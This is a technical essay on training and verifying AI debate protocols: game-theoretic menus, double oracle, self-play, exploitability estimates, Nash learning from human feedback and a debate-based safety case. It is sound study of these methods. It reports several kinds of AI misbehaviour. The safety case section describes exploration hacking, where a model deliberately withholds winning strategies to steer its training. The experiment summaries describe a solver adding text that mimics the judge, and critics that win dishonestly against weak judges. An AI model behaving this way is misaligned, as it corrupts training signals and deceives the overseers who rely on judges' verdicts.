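Suppose now that Alice argues for Bali and Bob against it, and each submits one sealed argument. A language model proposes "beaches" and "temples" for Alice, and "rain" and "crowds" for Bob. It overlooks Bob's objection that the traveller's passport will be late. Let Alice's chances of winning be these:

| | Bob: "rain" | Bob: "crowds" | Bob: "passport" (omitted) |
|---|---|---|---|
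| Alice: "beaches" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Alice: "temples" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

On the menu, each debater's optimal strategy is to choose between the two listed arguments with equal probability. Alice then wins with probability 0.7. Neither debater can gain by switching to another listed argument, so the solver has found an exact equilibrium, with zero exploitability within the menu. But once Bob thinks of the passport argument, which is not on the menu, he always raises it, and Alice's probability of winning falls to 0.1.

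The model may also have left out one of Alice's arguments. Suppose she can point to the expedited passport service, and that this wins with probability 0.6 against "rain" or "crowds" and 0.9 against "passport". The value of the game then rises to 19/30, about 0.63, and Alice is the favourite again. Adding arguments for one side never hurts that side, but when both lists are incomplete, the computed value can be too high or too low.

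A longer list makes such omissions less likely, but it also makes the game tree much larger. If the model produces the passport objection once in every hundred attempts, 20 independent attempts miss it 82% of the time. For a 95% chance of including it, the model needs 299 attempts. If all 299 gave different candidates at each turn, a debate of six statements would have about 7 × 10^14 leaves. Even then, an objection that the model produces once in a million attempts would almost certainly be missing, though it might decide the debate. The low effective branching of language models makes omissions more likely, because most attempts repeat the same few likely points.

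### What an error bound would need to know

Let P and Q be the strategies that the solver finds for Alice and Bob on the menu, and let v be the value of the full game. Then

min over all j of M(P, j) ≤ v ≤ max over all i of M(i, Q),

where i and j run over every possible statement, listed or not. In the example without the expedited service, the left side is 0.1 and the right side 0.7. If the two sides are close, the menu's solution is nearly optimal in the full game, however anyone chose the menu. But computing either side means finding the best reply among 10^705 statements. The menu was supposed to make that search unnecessary.

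When the debaters hear each other, a bound must also account for the rest of the debate. Suppose that at every position on the menu's tree, the best omitted statement would improve the speaker's chance of winning by at most δ over the best listed one, assuming perfect play afterwards. In a debate of six statements, Alice and Bob each speak three times, so the menu's value differs from the true value by at most 3δ. But establishing δ requires knowing how the debate would continue after each omitted statement, and those continuations make up nearly all of the full debate tree.

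Computing the bounds from poker requires similar information. *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2014) gives bounds that depend on how much the payoffs differ between situations that the solver merges, and one version weights these differences by the probability of reaching each situation. But in a debate, an argument that nobody has thought of has no verdict, so there is no payoff to compare.

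A developer could still obtain a bound if the judge had a suitable structure. For instance, if a theorem guaranteed that no objection outside certain categories could change the judge's opinion by more than 0.05, the solver would only have to search those categories. No such theorem exists for a human judge or a general-purpose language model.

### Letting the menu grow

The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, starts by solving the game on the current list. It then finds each player's best response among all possible statements, adds any that the list lacks and solves the game again. In the Bali debate, the first search would find "passport" and the second the expedited service. The third would find nothing new, so the algorithm would stop at the true value of 19/30.

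*CAP-DO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with a trained model that chooses the first menu. In its test games, a defender inspects three targets and an attacker attacks three. With 40 targets, each player has 9,880 possible actions. The model, trained on earlier games of the same kind, proposes 50 actions for each side. The program solves this small game, then compares the two sides of the inequality above by checking all 9,880 actions. It accepts the solution only if the gap is at most 5% of a standard payoff scale. With up to three rounds of adding actions to the menu, it certified 90.7% of 150 test games, compared with 52.7% when a hand-written rule chose the first menu. With up to ten rounds, it certified all of them.

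The same experiments included a smaller version with 560 actions per player. There, solutions based only on the menu of a simple learned model, without the full check, had a gap of 0.526 at the 95th percentile. Including both players' best responses reduced the gap to 0.042. Checking only the attacker's replies gave a false-acceptance rate of 36%. A debate solver would similarly have to look for omitted arguments on both sides.

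A debate solver can't go through every statement this way. Even with a perfect oracle, Zhang and Sandholm proved in 2024 that double oracle can keep adding to the menu for exponentially many rounds in the worst case. In practice, developers use approximate best responses. The usual method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), trains a new policy against the current mixture instead of searching for the best possible one. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) notes that exact best responses are rarely tractable. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) adds that large applications usually approximate the solution of the restricted game as well.

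Language models can search for new candidates. Gemp and colleagues had a model suggest new tones for the fruit-trading game, tested each against the current equilibrium and kept the best. This added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic" to the initial list of "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any". In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), the model writes each new strategy as a program, which people can read more easily than a neural network. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) applies PSRO to exchanges of argument and counterargument, but the goal is agreement rather than victory.

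With such an oracle, the loop may stop because the menu already contains every argument that matters or because the model failed to find a missing one, and the developer can't tell which. Failure is a particular danger when the same model wrote the original menu, because it will rarely find a best response that it rarely produces as a candidate. If the search finds the passport objection, the developer learns that the old solution was wrong by at least 0.6, but if it finds nothing, the developer still has no computed value for either side of the inequality.

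## Training language models by self-play: what it reaches and what can be checked

AI developers use self-play to train language models to debate, rather than solving a menu or any other version of the game tree. Self-play needs neither a list of candidate arguments nor a best-response oracle, but it lacks the guarantees of methods that require either one.

### What one round of training does

A typical round has four steps:

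1. The policy receives a question and writes both sides of a debate, drawing each token at random from its own predictions.
2. The judge reads the transcript and names a winner, or divides the reward between the two sides.
3. The training program compares each debater's reward with the average for debates on the same question.
4. The program changes the network's parameters slightly, so that statements with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

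Even a billion debates of 900 tokens would cover only about one in 10^4220 of the possible transcripts, so a trained debater can do well in a new debate only by generalising. It may learn from a debate about Bali that missing documents can ruin a trip, and use this in a debate about Japan. It may also learn that the judge favours long statements. The theorems about zero-sum games don't cover generalisation, although the whole result of training depends on it.

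Sampling also makes training slow to find unusual arguments. Return to the debate in which Alice argues for Bali, choosing between "beaches" and "temples" with equal probability. Bob wins with probability 0.3 if he objects to the rain or the crowds, and 0.9 if he brings up the passport. Suppose his policy keeps a separate score for each argument. On average, one round changes an argument's score in proportion to

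p × (r − r̄),

where p is the probability that he uses the argument, r is its reward and r̄ is his average reward. If he uses all three arguments equally often, this is 1/3 × (0.9 − 0.5), or about 0.13, for the passport. If he brings it up once in a million debates, it is only 6 × 10^−7, over 200,000 times smaller. In 100,000 debates, he has about a 10% chance of trying the objection even once.

CFR avoids this problem in small games because it computes the value of every option, including those the player never uses. A policy trained on samples learns only from the outputs it has sampled and whatever carries over from similar cases.

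### The training claim in the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out such an argument for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. Its first main claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game. This claim has three parts:

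- Some pair of models is in approximate equilibrium and needs only a realistic amount of computation.
- Training has converged to a local equilibrium, meaning that neither model gains from small changes.
- The local equilibrium is also approximately global, so larger changes wouldn't help much either.

The sketch needs a mathematical proof that efficient models exist, and relies on prover-estimator debate for that proof. To show that training has converged, a developer would point to diminishing returns and check that the outputs look reasonable. The Bali debate would pass this test even though Bob could win 90% of the debates by bringing up the passport. His win rate would settle at 30% and Alice's at 70%, and neither would improve for a long time.

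The tractability of zero-sum games matters for the step from local to global, where the sketch must argue that training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time. As "weak evidence", the sketch cites the result that tabular Stackelberg games can be solved in "polynomial (indeed linear) time", but it notes that "our game is not tabular".

If the first player commits to a single move, one pass through the table is enough to find the equilibrium, so the time is linear in the size of the table. For a debate with one 150-token statement from each side, however, the table has about 10^1410 entries. This linear-time result does mean that debate avoids the extra difficulty of general-sum games, but it gives no reason to expect that gradient descent will succeed on a table too large to write down.

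Buhl and colleagues say there is still significant uncertainty about whether gradient descent can reach the equilibrium in realistic training time. One reason they give for pessimism is that a model may rely on heuristics learned from many examples, and turning these into step-by-step arguments might require very large argument trees. They hope that later theory will connect debate protocols to realistic training methods.

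Their equilibrium is also between policies, not between moves in a single debate. A policy determines how a model argues about every question, and the two models' policies are in equilibrium when neither model can raise its expected payoff by switching policies. Using policies as the rows of the table would make the table even larger.

Because the payoff is an average over questions, a policy can be close to equilibrium and still fail badly on some of them. If Alice can gain at most one percentage point by changing her policy, she may still be losing every debate on 1% of the questions when she could win them all. The average therefore gives a developer little assurance about the answer to any particular question. The sketch allows such failures because it covers only settings in which a few errors do little damage.

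In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues identify exploration hacking as the main way training could stop at the wrong equilibrium, though they call this view mostly a hunch. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids certain successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, Bob might know about the passport and keep quiet. They also list an ordinary local optimum as a possible failure and say they have no good evidence against it. The two failures look alike from the outside because in both cases Bob never raises the objection and the training curve is flat.

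### Estimating exploitability from one side

Unlike the solution of a linear program, a trained policy comes with no proof that it is optimal. To measure its exploitability, one needs the payoff against the worst possible opponent:

exploitability of P = v − min over j of M(P, j),

where v is the value of the game and j runs over everything the opponent could do.

A policy's payoff against any particular opponent is easy to estimate, however large the tree. With 10,000 debates, the margin of error is about one percentage point. Its lowest payoff against any possible opponent is much harder to find. Suppose that Alice's policy always gives the same reply to the same transcript. In a debate of six statements, Bob has about 10^2115 possible combinations of three statements. If someone proposes a winning combination, anyone can check it by running Alice's network and asking the judge, so finding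 one is a problem in NP. That is easier in principle than solving the whole debate, which can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE. But showing that Bob has no winning combination means ruling out all 10^2115, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every network and judge. Chen and colleagues assume an oracle that does this search, and count each use of it as a single step.

Developers can instead freeze Alice's policy and train a new opponent against it. Suppose the rules treat both debaters alike, so the value is 50%, and the new opponent wins 55% of its debates. Alice's policy is then at least five points from optimal. The gap could be larger, because another opponent might win 70% or even every debate. If the new opponent wins only 50%, the gap could still be anything from zero to 50 points. But with only 1,000 debates, a 55% win rate has a margin of error of about three points,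 so the data support a lower bound of only about two points.

When the debaters have different roles, nobody knows the game's value, and a developer has to train a new opponent against each debater. Suppose a new Bob holds the frozen Alice to a 40% win rate, while a new Alice wins 65% of debates against the frozen Bob. The frozen debaters' exploitabilities then add up to at least 25 percentage points, whatever the value is, so at least one debater is 12.5 points or more from optimal. The true exploitabilities may be much larger.

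The safety case sketch proposes a test of this kind, in which a developer keeps training Bob while holding Alice's policy fixed. If her reward doesn't fall much, Buhl and colleagues count this as evidence that she was not exploration hacking. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the new Bob finds weaknesses. If he starts from the same network, he may overlook the same arguments, or avoid them for the same reason.

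The sketch also suggests experiments on models with planted flaws. A developer could hide a weakness in Alice and count how often further training of Bob finds it, though unknown weaknesses may be harder to find.

### Experiments with trained debaters

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first clear evidence that training debaters by self-play helps a judge. They trained Llama3-8B, a small model by 2024 standards, to debate difficult questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained to imitate human verdicts, saw only their arguments and quotations. Each side made two speeches.

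After initial training on existing debates, the model debated itself. Whenever the debater in training had to speak, the program sampled two speeches and continued the debate from both, which gave four finished debates. It then made the speech with the better average result more likely. Each of the two training iterations added debates on 1,252 questions, with the debater arguing each side once, for a total of about 20,000 judged transcripts.

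Training raised the model's estimated winning rate against an average version of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate on 433 new questions. The debates seem to have helped mainly by presenting evidence. The trained model quoted almost twice as many words from the stories, and the judge was just as accurate after one speech per side, before either debater could answer the other. This is a problem for the argument that debate keeps debaters honest because opponents refute lies.

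The results give a lower bound on exploitability for the starting version of the debater, but not for the final one. The final debater won 82.5% of its matches against the starting version. Each match covered both sides of the question, so the value of the game was 50%, and the starting version was at least 32.5 percentage points from optimal. Arnesen and colleagues compared the final debater with other versions from the same training process, and their main results include no opponent trained to beat it.

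Kenton and colleagues used a much stronger model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on competition mathematics. The same network played Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each debate eight times. Alice's reward was her share of the eight votes and Bob's was the remaining share, apart from penalties for bad formatting and excessive length.

Without a critic, Alice learned to deceive the judge, for example by adding text that seemed to come from the judge. Her solutions earned higher rewards while becoming less accurate. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when training rewarded correct answers directly. Debate also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued, which matters more than the higher peak because developers can't tell when to stop training in domains with no answer key.

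Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training had settled. They note that a constant win rate in self-play is poor evidence of this, because both debaters may be improving at the same pace. So they had each version of Alice debate versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training, 5% of the total steps apart. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%. After that the results were fairly stable, with no clear cycles like those Hedge produces in the holiday debate.

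This supports the claim that training reached a local equilibrium, but it is weak evidence about a global one, since opponents from neighbouring stages of one training process are likely to have the same blind spots. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob against fixed solutions by Alice, which is close to the test in the safety case sketch. But they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, not for beating Alice, so the result does not estimate her exploitability. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but made only slow progress in persuading the judge.

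*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) replaces training with a method that takes less compute, in which the model writes up to 20 versions of a statement and keeps the one that does best. On ten programming problems, choosing proposals that the judge rated highly led to more wins but lower accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. Optimising the critic as well brought small gains that were not statistically significant. The same method could quickly give a lower bound on exploitability, but only for arguments that the model already produces fairly often.

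In other experiments, the critic learned to win dishonestly. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B as a weak judge. The solutions became more accurate, and debate did better than training a solver to persuade the judge without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the longer protocol, it first agreed the solution was correct, then attacked it in the last statement, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Wells and colleagues show one training run for each protocol, though they saw the same behaviour with a stronger judge.

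The critic's tactic works well against this judge. Training that came closer to the equilibrium would probably keep it, because the fault lies in the rules and the judge. The safety case sketch therefore treats the honesty of equilibrium play as a separate claim. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising spurious criticism or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train prover-estimator debate itself, using separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B as prover and estimator. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch, so that the estimator could keep up. They report that the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play, and conclude that good incentives at equilibrium don't reliably lead to equilibria that gradient-based training can learn.

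That is the gap in the safety case, but the experiment is weak evidence about larger models. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained it to match a stronger model's verdicts instead of to minimise the prover's reward, so the two models were not playing the zero-sum game in the theorem. They argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but that is hard to establish with a model of a billion parameters.

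These projects report win rates, accuracy, the judge's errors and the estimator's calibration, but none presents exploitability as a main result. Carro and colleagues, who review most of this work, call debate training promising but say that preventing debaters from exploiting the judge is still an open problem.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A neighbouring field, learning from human feedback, has convergence theorems for language models. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), two policies each write a response to the same prompt, and a preference model estimates the probability that people would prefer one response to the other. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This constant-sum game resembles a debate in which each side makes one statement without seeing the other's, except that neither response has to attack the other.

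The method adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy μ, usually the model before this stage of training. When policy π faces π′, its payoff is

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ).

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that people prefer π's response, KL measures how far a policy has moved from μ, and τ sets the size of the penalty. The paper's algorithm, Nash-MD, first mixes the current policy π_t with the reference to get a policy ν, and then improves on ν:

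ν(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) μ(y)^(ητ),

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ ν(y) × exp(η P(y ≻ ν)).

The second line is the multiplicative weights update, with P(y ≻ ν) as the payoff of response y. The pull towards μ stops the policy from circling. The paper proves that the last policy, not just the average over all rounds, approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game, with an error of order 1/T after T rounds. A developer could therefore keep the final model.

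But the theorem covers only the policies that these exact steps produce. Each step updates the probability of every possible response, of which there are 10^705 at a length of 150 tokens, using each one's average preference against the whole of ν. A real training program samples some responses and changes parameters that all responses share, which introduces errors that the 1/T bound doesn't cover.

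The penalty also changes the game. In the simultaneous holiday debate, with τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that picks each option half the time, Alice says Alaska with probability 0.647 instead of 0.625, and Bob objects to the cold with probability 0.587. Her strategy then guarantees her 0.612, only slightly less than the game's value of 0.625.

The effect can be much larger when a good argument is unlikely under the reference policy. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the penalised equilibrium never gives a response more than e^(1/τ) times its probability under μ. With τ = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference model raises the passport objection once in a million debates, Bob will raise it in at most 2.2% of them, even though it is by far his best argument against Bali. The two policies can be exactly at the penalised equilibrium while an opponent without the penalty would beat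 Alice nine times out of ten. Halving τ raises the factor to about 485 million, which removes the limit on the passport objection, but an argument with a reference probability of 10^−12 would still almost never appear.

Later work relaxes some of these conditions. According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), existing algorithms either guarantee convergence only for the average policy or add an extra penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The paper proves that the last policy converges at a rate that depends on the structure of the preferences, and that the extra penalty is unnecessary when this structure meets a certain condition. Like Nash-MD, its algorithm updates a whole distribution over responses at once.

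*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) comes closer to actual training. It gives high-probability guarantees for a method that updates a policy's parameters instead of a separate probability for each response. The paper notes that less is known about penalised objectives in this setting. Such theorems usually require a fairly simple relation between parameters and probabilities, which a large language model doesn't have. Most of this literature studies single responses, but in a debate with several visible statements, a policy must cover every transcript that could precede its next statement.

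### When the debaters do not know the judge

Nash learning fixes the preference model, and Chen and colleagues likewise assume that the debaters face one payoff matrix throughout. Lechner and colleagues drop that assumption, so the debaters must learn from the verdicts alone how the judge decides. Lechner and colleagues measure success by how often Alice proposes a wrong answer over T questions, and ask what each debater should aim for to keep that number low.

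Winning as often as possible in the worst case is a poor aim for Bob. In that case, Alice always proposes the truth with an irrefutable argument, so Bob loses every round whatever he does. Every strategy is then equally good by this standard, including one that never tries to rebut her.

An example with a single yes-or-no question shows the harm Bob can do by agreeing with Alice. Alice picks an answer and one of two arguments. One argument makes the judge name the true answer whatever Bob says, and the other makes the judge adopt the answer Bob endorses. Alice doesn't know which argument is which, and she keeps her choice until she loses. With probability 1/4, she starts with the false answer and the argument that leaves the decision to Bob. If Bob agrees with her, she wins and repeats the false answer every round, so the expected number of wrong answers over T rounds is at least T/4. If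 Bob always contradicts her, she discards each bad combination of answer and argument after one loss, and the expected number is at most 1.5.

Lechner and colleagues propose that Bob should instead minimise a form of regret, which ignores the U rounds in which Alice gave an irrefutable argument for the true answer. All her mistakes fall in the other T − U rounds. Since exactly one debater loses each round, T equals Alice's losses plus Bob's losses. This gives

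mistakes ≤ T − U = Alice's losses + (Bob's losses − U).

The last bracket is Bob's regret, so if both debaters learn to keep their regret low, Alice makes few mistakes. In practice, training with opposed rewards would also teach Bob to contradict Alice in the example, because he wins by doing so. The example illustrates a risk of using a worst-case objective more than it predicts how trained debaters behave.

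Even the better objective, minimising worst-case regret, can fail. In another example, all possible judges agree on the right answer to every question but one. Debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake, but debaters who each minimise their own worst-case regret can be wrong half the time.

The results on unreliable judges matter more for practice. Let d be the worst-case number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes with a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some classes of judges, k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to kd. A randomised method for cooperating debaters keeps the expected number below 16kd for every class of judges with finite d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each question, k false labels add little more than k mistakes.

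The problem appears even when every question has the same answer and the debaters only have to find out whether it is yes or no. With a reliable judge, they can keep the expected number of mistakes below nine, however many questions they face. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts on average, the expected number of mistakes can be at least 1.5k, whatever the debaters do. A judge who errs in 2% of the rounds can therefore leave them with wrong answers in at least 3%, and more training doesn't lower that rate.

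These theorems assume an unfavourable sequence of questions and only one verdict on each. Developers can have a judge assess the same debate many times, as Kenton and colleagues did, although that averages out only random errors. Pretraining also gives a model a lot of information about how people and other models judge arguments. The theorems describe a way debate training can fail even if the debaters have unlimited computing power, but they don't show that it will fail.

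### The comparison with Go

One reply to these difficulties is that programs trained by self-play beat the best human Go players without solving the game, after seeing a negligible fraction of its positions. Generalisation can evidently produce strong play in positions a program has never seen, which is a good reason to expect that self-play will produce very strong debaters.

Self-play can produce a strong player without reaching an equilibrium, because a player can beat every opponent it meets in training and still lose to one it hasn't met. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, a superhuman Go program. In later tests, the adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the adversary. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself without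 learning to counter this style of attack.

The arguments for honesty rely on the equilibrium property. A false answer is supposed to lose because the opponent will find the best refutation. If neither debater has learned to find it, Alice can win with the false answer, and self-play gives her no incentive to change. This can happen even if she and Bob both argue better than any human.

A missed refutation is also harder to detect in debate than in Go. When a Go program overlooks a move, it loses the game, and its developers can see the loss. When Bob overlooks a flaw in Alice's argument, the judge accepts a false answer and the training program records a normal win for Alice. Kenton and colleagues could detect such cases because their mathematics problems came with an answer key. The questions for which people most want debate have no answer key, so the developer would need a stronger critic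 to notice the error.
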